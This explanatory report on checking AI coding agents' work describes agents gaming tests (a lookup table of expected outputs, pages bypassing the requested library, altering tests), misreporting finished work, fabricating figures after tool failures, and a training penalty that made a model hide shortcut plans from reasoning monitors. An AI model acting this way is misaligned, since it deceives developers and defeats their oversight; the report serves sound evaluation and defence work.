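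The source of the expected result also explains why execution looks useful in some experiments and unhelpful in others. In the Self-Debug experiments, the tests came with the task, so each failure gave the model new information about what the code should do. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment mostly had to decide for themselves what to test, so they could build their own misunderstandings into the tests.

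Asking another model to review the work was not a reliable check. Each of the ten models in BOBA-Bench reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. On average they judged 53% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven reviewers accepted most of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct work. They were also much more lenient with their own mistakes than with those of other models.

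The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong work and 7.8% of the correct work. If it reviewed 1,000 requests and 8.6% of them were wrong, the average rate of new failures in the chains, it would catch 20 of the 86 mistakes and raise 71 false alarms. The mistakes in this experiment are hard to spot because the agent that made them had already missed them, but a reviewer has to catch such mistakes in practice.

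### When to ask for an outside check

An outside check can help even when it gives the agent little information. In BOBA-Bench, a single "verification failed" message and one repair round raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. In a related experiment, once the agent had repaired a mistake, that mistake no longer made the next request more likely to fail.

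The repairs also broke some working features. The share of chains in which this happened at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. More than half of the mistakes usually remained after the repair round, so the check has to run again.

Few developers have hidden tests for every request, but a person who tries the new feature can often see that something is wrong. That person will also sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated these false alarms by rejecting correct submissions at random, with the agent keeping its conversation throughout the chain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, perfect checking raised the share of chains completed from 44% to 60%. The share was 58% when the checker also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 47% when it rejected half of them.

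False alarms did more harm when the agent had to respond in a new conversation. In tests with one false alarm per ten correct submissions, 3.5–11.4% of the unnecessary repairs that followed false alarms broke something that worked, compared with less than 2% when the agent still had its earlier conversation. It is therefore better to return the result to the conversation in which the agent did the work.

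The best time for an outside check is before other work depends on the result. Suppose 4% of an agent's changes go wrong and someone checks after every fifth change. About 18% of the checks will find a problem. It could be in any of the last five changes, and the agent may already have built on it. If someone checks after every change, a new problem must come from the latest one.

Running existing tests this often is cheap. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each check costs about a tenth of a cent in computing, and a typical check took 16 or 17 seconds. Writing the tests costs far more, and so does a person's time. When a person has to do the checking, they should start with the requests that later work depends on. For example, the dashboard's owner should open the page for a shop with no sales before asking the agent for growth figures based on the average, but can check a button's new colour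 later.

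## Finding work that passes the tests but misses the request

Suppose the dashboard's owner now asks for growth figures, calculated in one shared module so that a monthly email can use them too. The tests open only the dashboard, and they all pass.

The agent may have built the module and connected both the page and the email to it, but overlooked refunds. The work is then honest but incomplete, and the final message may even mention the omission. Or the agent may have built only what the tests check, by putting the calculation directly into the dashboard page and leaving the shared module empty. Writing a page that recognises the test shop and displays stored figures would be deliberate gaming, because such code has no use except to pass the tests.

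Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean satisfying the measure of success without doing what was asked. Some apply the term to any work that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones, and others only to deliberate gaming, so their published rates are hard to compare. The difference also matters to the owner, because refunds need a little more work and the empty module needs building, but a page written to fool a test is a reason to doubt everything else from the same run.

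### How far visible tests overstate large programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest reads the JSON data format and takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version. The largest is the core of an operating system, at 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which covered one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately that it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test asked for all three in one query. The specification already required such combinations, and the reference programs passed both sets of tests. The researchers then computed

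gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines.

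Length is still a poor predictor of the gap for any single program, since it explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some long programs were easy to divide into independent parts, and some short ones had features that interacted in difficult ways. A few gaps are also based on very few tests. One database task has 11 hidden tests, so each failure adds 9 points to the gap.

The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex stored the expected results of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up instead of compiling anything. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness selected the lookup table because it selected versions by their visible score.

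Selection of this kind can make gaming common in the finished work even when it is rare among the attempts. Suppose 2% of attempts game the tests, and these outscore every honest attempt. A harness that keeps the best of 50 independent attempts will then keep a gamed one 64% of the time.

### Gaming or weak engineering

Much of the evidence Zhao and colleagues present suggests ordinary weak engineering, although they call the whole gap reward hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. Far more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. In one database, the code that grouped rows could not find columns added by the code that joined tables, a mistake an inexperienced programmer could make without thinking about the tests. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

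Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as a habit of gaming the tests. In another experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do that work once the visible tests covered it. More tests don't help much when the agent can't build the features they check. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

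The clearest counterexample is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming those tests cannot explain its results. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The developers had relied on a large public test suite that could not reveal this problem because it checks only valid programs.

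The gap is therefore a good measure of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

### When the requested part goes unused

A program can also behave perfectly and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to recreate an interactive data table in Angular, a framework for building web pages. The specification was the original table, written in React, a rival framework. The researchers asked for a library, meaning a set of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own pages.

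A hidden suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. The tests ran on a demonstration page because a library does nothing until a page uses it. In some runs, the agent could call the tests while it worked and see their names and whether they passed, but not their code. One version of the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and a looser version omitted that warning.

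The researchers then examined four features of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating with the keyboard. For each one, they checked whether the demonstration page used the library or contained its own copy of the code.

| Agent's model | Tests available during the work | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
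| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the page bypassed at least one of the four parts. Across those seven runs, the libraries contained 12 parts that the pages never used and lacked another eight. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

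Agents without access to the tests built real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which did not cover clicking or dragging. Their low scores accurately reflected the missing behaviours. When agents had access to the tests, the score no longer distinguished a finished library from a page that merely looked like one.

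Some of the agents' written plans match this pattern. In one run with the tests, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In a run without the tests, it planned reusable pieces "rather than a demo". Ma and colleagues decline to call the result reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them. They leave open whether the agents knew they were missing the purpose of the request.

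Eighteen runs on one task can show that this happens, but not how often. With only three runs in each group, Claude's better record with the warning may be due to chance, and the two prompts also differed in other ways. The comparison with the runs without tests is uneven as well, because those agents built no demonstration page and so had nowhere to put a second copy of the code. The researchers instead connected the libraries to test pages themselves.

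The tests also helped a lot. In four runs, Claude produced a table that passed every test and used its own library throughout. In those runs, it still left out the package file needed to publish the library and wrote no unit tests of its own, although it had produced both in every run without the tests. A developer could prevent the main failure by adding a check that the page contains no copy of the library's logic, but the experiment did not try this.

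### How training on test results can teach shortcuts

Tests guide an agent during a job, and developers also use them to train the model. If a shortcut passes the tests in training, the model can learn to keep using it.

Training models on the results of running their code is several years old. CodeRL (2022) and RLTF (2023) rewarded models for code that passed unit tests, and LETI trained a model on error messages and labels marking each program correct or incorrect. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several programs for the same task, and the harness runs each one and scores it by the checks it passes. Training then makes the better-scoring programs more likely and the worse ones less likely.

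The score depends only on the result, not on how the agent got it. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug ten times. Two attempts repair it properly, one copies a published fix, and seven fail. All three passing attempts earn the same reward, so training reinforces copying as well as proper repair. On a bug that the model can't yet repair, the copied fix may be the only attempt that earns a reward. Tests that require details missing from the bug report have the same effect, because usually only an agent that has seen the answer can pass them.

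In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed attempts at bug-fixing tasks by Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's models, during training. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. Even so, 30% of the attempts fitted the code too closely to visible tests, 8% interfered with the programs that ran the tests, and 4% changed the tests' expected results. These attempts passed less often than the 60% average, but the 4% of attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, so the reward favoured retrieval.

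The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, opened files and network requests. The model loses reward if the record matches any shortcut on a list of known ones. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts during training and adds them to the list. The table compares a model trained without the monitor to one trained with it, using averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

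| Result on the benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who compared only the total scores would choose the worse model. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, though, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to identify clean passes, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean.

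According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2026 benchmark by Thaman also found that this kind of training, reinforcement learning, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Better checks on training tasks can reduce the problem. Mishra and colleagues train on a task only if a correct program passes its checks and several deliberately faulty ones fail. In one of their tasks, the harness also marks the end of each test record with a fresh random code. A program that reports success without a valid record earns no credit for a pass, and the harness logs a fault in the test system.

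### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that plans a shortcut often mentions it there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally penalised such remarks in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The penalty was meant for shortcuts but also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

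According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the last two measures count the same shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

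In a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run. This does not show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway as training went on.

Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The Qwen Team's monitor avoids some of this danger because it checks the agent's actions, such as opening a file that contains the solution. An agent has to open that file to copy it, even if it leaves the plan out of its reasoning. A plan to cheat in the reasoning is strong evidence of gaming, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty, particularly if the developer trained the model to leave such plans out.

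### How often current models take shortcuts

A direct way to measure gaming is to leave a shortcut where an agent can find it and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did this with 89 command-line tasks. Each task had an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests. The system recorded every time an agent opened one of those files, so nobody had to guess from the finished work whether the agent had used the shortcut.

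Five agents attempted each task under five prompts. The first contained no warning. The second said the environment might allow an unintended solution and told the agent to avoid it. The third warned of an information leak, the fourth forbade opening solutions or tests, and the fifth forbade reading that particular folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Warned of a leak | Solutions and tests forbidden | Folder forbidden |
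|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Prompts that described the shortcut and forbade it worked well for most models. The general warning roughly halved how often four of the five models opened the files. It is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a leak would normally close it. Gemini opened the files more often after this warning, though the increase could be chance. A rate of 0% in about 88 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%.

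Agents can interpret a ban narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder's contents, but it ran the solution script stored there and reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it.

The system recorded only the shortcut that the researchers had planted, so these rates do not cover other kinds of gaming. Not every recorded case was clearly dishonest. The note in the folder explained what the files were for and did not forbid anyone to open them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The first column therefore probably overstates deliberate gaming, while the last two record breaches of an explicit instruction.

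The results depend heavily on which shortcut is tested. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by gaming them, the models did so on 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of gaming by coding agents, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed ImpossibleBench least.

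Developers' own measurements vary in the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview coding tasks that had no honest solution. The model gamed 37.5% of them without a warning and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to, according to the summary *Reward Hacking*. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that required operating programs on a screen, the warning lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game the grading in rare cases during training.

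The rate of gaming on an impossible task shows what an agent may do when it gets stuck, but it does not predict how often the agent will game an ordinary task. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on harder tasks. A developer should therefore state in the prompt that the agent may report a problem as unsolved, forbid any known shortcut by name, and still inspect the result.

Asking the agent to check its own work for gaming is a less dependable remedy. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In 78.5% of cases, the program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the larger system around it. When the agents reviewed their work for gaming after each apparent improvement, that share fell to 59.1%. On scheduling and packing problems, the same review raised the rate of empty improvements from 44.1% to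 64.8%.

### Inspecting finished work

The natural first step is to run hidden tests that differ from the visible ones in more than the numbers they use. They should combine features and include input the program should reject. For the growth figures, one hidden test could compare a shop with no sales to one with sales, and another could check the monthly email. The developer should store these tests on a machine or account the agent cannot reach. If the agent's code passes the visible tests but fails many hidden ones, the developer has to read it to learn whether the cause is a missing feature, an unused module or a stored answer.

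A copied solution also passes hidden tests, and those tests can't show whether the program uses the parts the owner asked for. A developer can check this by disabling a part and running the tests again. Ma and colleagues did this by replacing the library's code with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed because the page was using its own copy. In a Claude run with the same total score, 12 of the 29 failed.

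Even in the Claude run, 17 tests passed with the resizing code disabled, so the developer should look for new failures and not expect every test to fail. If there are none, either the program does not use the disabled code or the tests do not exercise it. For the shared growth module, searching the code for calls to it would show which is true.

Even when the rest of the patch is too long to read, the developer should separately compare the test files, and the settings that decide which tests run, with the versions from before the job. A renamed function is a good reason to edit a test, but a deleted assertion, a looser expected value or a newly skipped test needs an explanation. The safest check is to restore the original tests, run them on a clean copy of the finished code and examine each failure.

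The last step is to compare the agent's final message with the harness's log. If the agent claims that all tests passed, the log should contain a full test run after the last edit, with the expected number of tests and an exit code of 0. If the agent lists a component, that component should exist and be in use. The GPT-5.5 agent that wrote no library still reported a finished reimplementation with sorting, selection and resizing. As with the silent misses in BOBA-Bench, no one can tell that such a claim is false without checking it.

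Searching the agent's reasoning for a plan to deceive is not enough to catch false reports. The post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misreport their work without any such plan in their reasoning. A typical line before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done." The cause may be a habit of writing confident summaries.

Another model can help read long logs, but it will miss some gaming. In a set of 517 recorded runs that Zhao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the gaming. For important work, a person should at least check which files the agent opened and where it got any code it did not write. If the log shows that the agent copied a stored solution, the developer should remove the file and start a new run from the original code. More tests would not help, since the copied solution may well pass them all.

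## Handling tool results that are wrong, missing or incomplete

An honest agent can still produce wrong work if a tool returns misleading results. Suppose the dashboard's owner asks an agent to convert each shop's monthly sales to dollars and email the totals to the shops. The agent has to look up exchange rates, query the sales database and send messages, and any of these steps can go wrong even if the agent makes no mistake.

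| Fault | Example | What the agent sees | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong value | The currency service returns last year's rate | A normal result | Compare it with an independent source |
| Error message | The database refuses the connection | An explicit failure | Retry a temporary fault once or twice, then use another source or report the failure |
| Empty result | The query finds no sales for a shop | A normal result, which may be true | Run the same query for a shop that certainly has sales |
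| Incomplete result | The database returns 100 of 250 sales | A normal result | Compare the number of rows with the expected total |
| Unconfirmed or half-finished action | The connection drops while the emails go out | A timeout, or a report of success that covers only some emails | Find out which emails went out before sending any again |

An error message is the easiest faulty tool result to handle because the agent can see that something failed. An outdated exchange rate is harder to catch because it looks the same as a current one. These faults are accidental, but content that an attacker plants in a tool result needs further defences.

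### How often agents accept a wrong value

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and corrupted their output. The first tool was web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible but false answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a model that reads documents for the agent and summarizes them. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The third tool was a code executor for arithmetic. The test harness changed every number in its output by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

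The adoption rate measures how often the agent's final answer contained the false content in runs where a tool returned it. The override rate measures the same thing, but only for questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Average of 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
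| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The agents also accepted cruder errors, including 12.6% of unrelated search answers (such as "11" for the chancellor's name) and 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of more than two.

The models differed most on arithmetic, where Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the corrupted results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. On web search, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41.1%. In a smaller test of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49–59% of the false answers. Their override rates were 33–40%, but with so few questions, these rates could be off by more than ten points.

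On arithmetic, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, so they are worse at catching errors that look ordinary. However, the prompt told the agents to use the code executor, which may have discouraged them from trusting their own arithmetic. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the tool.

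Errors lowered success rates more in tasks that needed two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and use that number in a calculation. When both tools returned correct results, the models solved 98.4% of the 54 tasks using search and the code executor, and 98.8% using the sub-agent and the code executor. When both tools returned plausible errors, those rates fell to 19.8% and 26.2%.

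The agents' reasoning often mentioned the conflict, but they still gave the wrong answer. When Qwen3-235B-Think adopted a corrupted calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained false content included a warning to the user.

### When trusting the tool makes sense

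Yang and colleagues measured the adoption rate only where the tool was wrong, so a high rate does not prove that agents trust tools too much. In ordinary use, a good tool is usually right. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and a tool on 1%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, only the model is wrong on 99, only the tool on 9, and both on 1. The tool is therefore right in about nine of ten disagreements. An agent that always follows the tool makes 10 mistakes, compared with 100 if it always follows its own answer.

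The benefit of search in the experiment was also large. Six of the models averaged about 53% without search and 94% when the search results were correct. For a fact that changed last week, or a document that only the sub-agent has read, the agent may have no better source than what the tool or sub-agent returns.

Agents may also resist natural errors better than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 calls where the tool was wrong and the agent already had the right answer, the agent switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. This figure is approximate because another model judged which tool outputs were wrong.

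Trusting the tool over the model is a good rule only when the tool is more reliable on the question being asked. If each is wrong 1% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. All 14 models in the overreliance study correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted search. A tool's average error rate is a poor guide to whether a model should trust it on such easy questions.

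The harm a mistake would do also matters. In the example with 1,000 questions, the tool is right in 99 of the disagreements and wrong in 9 or 10. If acting on a wrong value does more than about ten times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the agent should not use a disputed value without another check. Checking only the disagreements would cover about 11% of the questions and catch at least nine of the ten tool errors. Long jobs need more care, because an agent that relies on 20 results, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has an 18% chance of using at least one wrong result.

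Tool errors also tend to cluster. A currency service that is wrong 1% of the time may be right for 99 days and wrong for all of the next, and on that day the agent should not trust it at all. If errors were independent, three disagreements in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so a harness that detects such a run should stop using the tool until someone has checked it.

Agents do not reliably make these distinctions themselves. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by the links between them. The agents adopted almost all of its output, and stronger models adopted more of it, even where they had better alternatives. The paper concludes that developers have to build selective tool use into the system instead of expecting better models to provide it.

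### When a tool is worse than none

Comparing good tool results with bad ones cannot show whether the agent would have done better without the tool, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a condition with no evidence in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the agent loop and prompt fixed and returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. In the misleading condition, each search returned a paragraph from the wrong page. They used HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FEVER, where the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. They also ran a small test with a faulty calculator.

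The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, gives the share of runs that would have to be misleading before the agent did better without the tool:

break-even share = (correct − none) / (correct − misleading)

| Task and model | Correct | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
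| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| School maths with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, misleading results were much worse than no results. But the tool would have to mislead the agent in at least a fifth of runs before removing it helped, which supports using tools that are mostly reliable. The break-even share is lower for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions because GPT-4o answers more of them correctly without the tool and so gains less from it.

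The true break-even shares may be somewhat lower, because the agents without evidence had to work through a search loop that returned nothing useful and might have done better if asked the question directly. The study also used only old models.

The agents recovered well when only the first search was misleading, but did much worse when every search was. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on HotpotQA with correct results throughout, 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, and 9.5 when every search returned a page on a related topic that didn't contain the answer.

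### Which remedies helped

Yang and colleagues added one instruction to the prompts of six models. The table shows how often the agents then adopted plausible false results.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
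| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking the agents to compare results with their own knowledge worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it also made them doubt correct results. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to verify did not have this effect, so it is the better default.

Other remedies were less effective. Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Training had mixed effects. Among the main methods, the one that achieved the largest reduction lowered adoption by about 6 percentage points in one model but raised it by 12 points in another. The researchers could tell correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly by reading three models' internal activity. Adjusting that activity reduced adoption, but strong adjustments also lowered accuracy when the tool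 was right.

The experiment probably understates how much verification can help, because it gave the agents no independent source to check against. A new search again supported the false answer, and the code executor applied the same error to every calculation in a problem. An agent could still have exposed the faulty executor by having it print the number 1. A harness can test a real service the same way, by regularly sending it a request with a known answer.

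Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues had the harness repeat each query and discard inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, this filtering removed nearly all the heavily corrupted results, but answers improved only a little because the model did not know enough to answer without the tool results. With Llama-3.1-8B, filtering made the answers worse.

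Models can also be too sceptical of tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models solving maths problems sometimes ignored correct tool results and sometimes trusted wrong ones. Its remedy is to calculate a confidence score from the model and tell the model to accept the tool's result if the score is above a threshold.

Search results need independent checks more than code output does. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that running code exposes some errors, while web search gives little sign of being wrong and tends to make agents overconfident. For important values, the harness should compare sources itself. For example, it could fetch an exchange rate from two unrelated providers and stop if the rates differ by more than 1%.

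### Error messages, empty results and missing rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what agents do when a tool call fails. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs, the researchers made one tool call fail in one of nine ways, and each task had another way to reach the answer. They graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure, or fabricated, meaning it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

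The agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. The table shows five of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

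Incomplete data caused the most trouble. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it had, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for this. The 38.3% may still understate the danger, because in about three in ten of these runs the fault never occurred or left the data unchanged.

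Kaynar and colleagues then varied only what the failed call returned. The agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with the message. A harness that detects missing rows should therefore withhold the data and return an error, which makes the agent more likely to look for another source.

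The harness can detect missing rows by getting a count from the database before requesting the sales, then comparing it with the number of rows returned. It can also check whether the service has marked the response as one page of several. An empty result needs a different test because a shop may have had no sales. If the same query also returns nothing for a busy shop, the query or the database is probably at fault.

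The researchers also built a monitor for the agents. After an error, a stronger model reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the monitor accepted a final answer, ordinary code checked that the answer's main figures appeared in a tool result or recalculated them from the retrieved rows. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. The monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice, which took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run.

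An earlier version of the check asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. Checking figures in code was more dependable, but it helped little with incomplete data, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. The fabrication rate there fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Telling the agents to be honest reduced fabrication after explicit errors but did not help with incomplete data.

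For explicit errors, the monitor's instructions are reasonable rules for any harness. The agent should retry once or twice after a timeout or a locked database, since these problems may clear up. If it is denied permission, retrying won't help, so it should use another permitted source or report the problem. If a file is missing, it should list the folder to look for the correct name, and never invent the contents.

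### Actions that may already have happened

Retrying a failed lookup is usually harmless, but retrying an action that seems to have failed can perform it twice. For example, if the connection drops after an email service accepts a message, the agent sees a timeout even though the message went out, and a retry sends a duplicate.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes four ways a tool's response can differ from what happened. The action may succeed but the response may time out; the action may succeed but its effect may not be visible yet when someone checks; only part of the action may succeed; or the action may fail because another program has changed the data in the meantime.

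Their method has the harness read the state back before any retry. The harness checks a precise condition for success and reaches one of three verdicts:

- True: the action worked, so the harness reports success.
- False: the action did not work, so the harness may retry it.
- Unknown: the harness waits and looks again.

The condition used to check a tool call's result has to cover every intended effect of the call. An invoice record may exist but lack its amount, so checking only that the record exists would miss the fault.

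Every attempt at an action also carries the same identifier, called an idempotency key. A service that supports these keys recognises a retry and does not repeat the work. In the study, the key depends partly on the time, so the harness has to create it once and reuse it. Otherwise, the service could treat a later retry as a new request.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. The first was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the second was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the method reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. It also raised the success rate on the first task from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking, so the benefit over a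 more careful agent may be smaller.

Most of the benefit came from checking. In a separate test on the customer task, agents that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs, compared with 72% for those that checked and then retried if necessary, and 80% for those that checked but never retried. The difference between the last two could be chance, but the results don't support retrying by default. If a harness still can't determine whether a payment or message went through, it should stop and ask a person.

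### When the agent should decline

Retries and second sources cannot help if the job needs a tool that the agent does not have. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop in such cases, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent can complete one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as the removal of a required tool, that should make the agent decline or ask for clarification. A model earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

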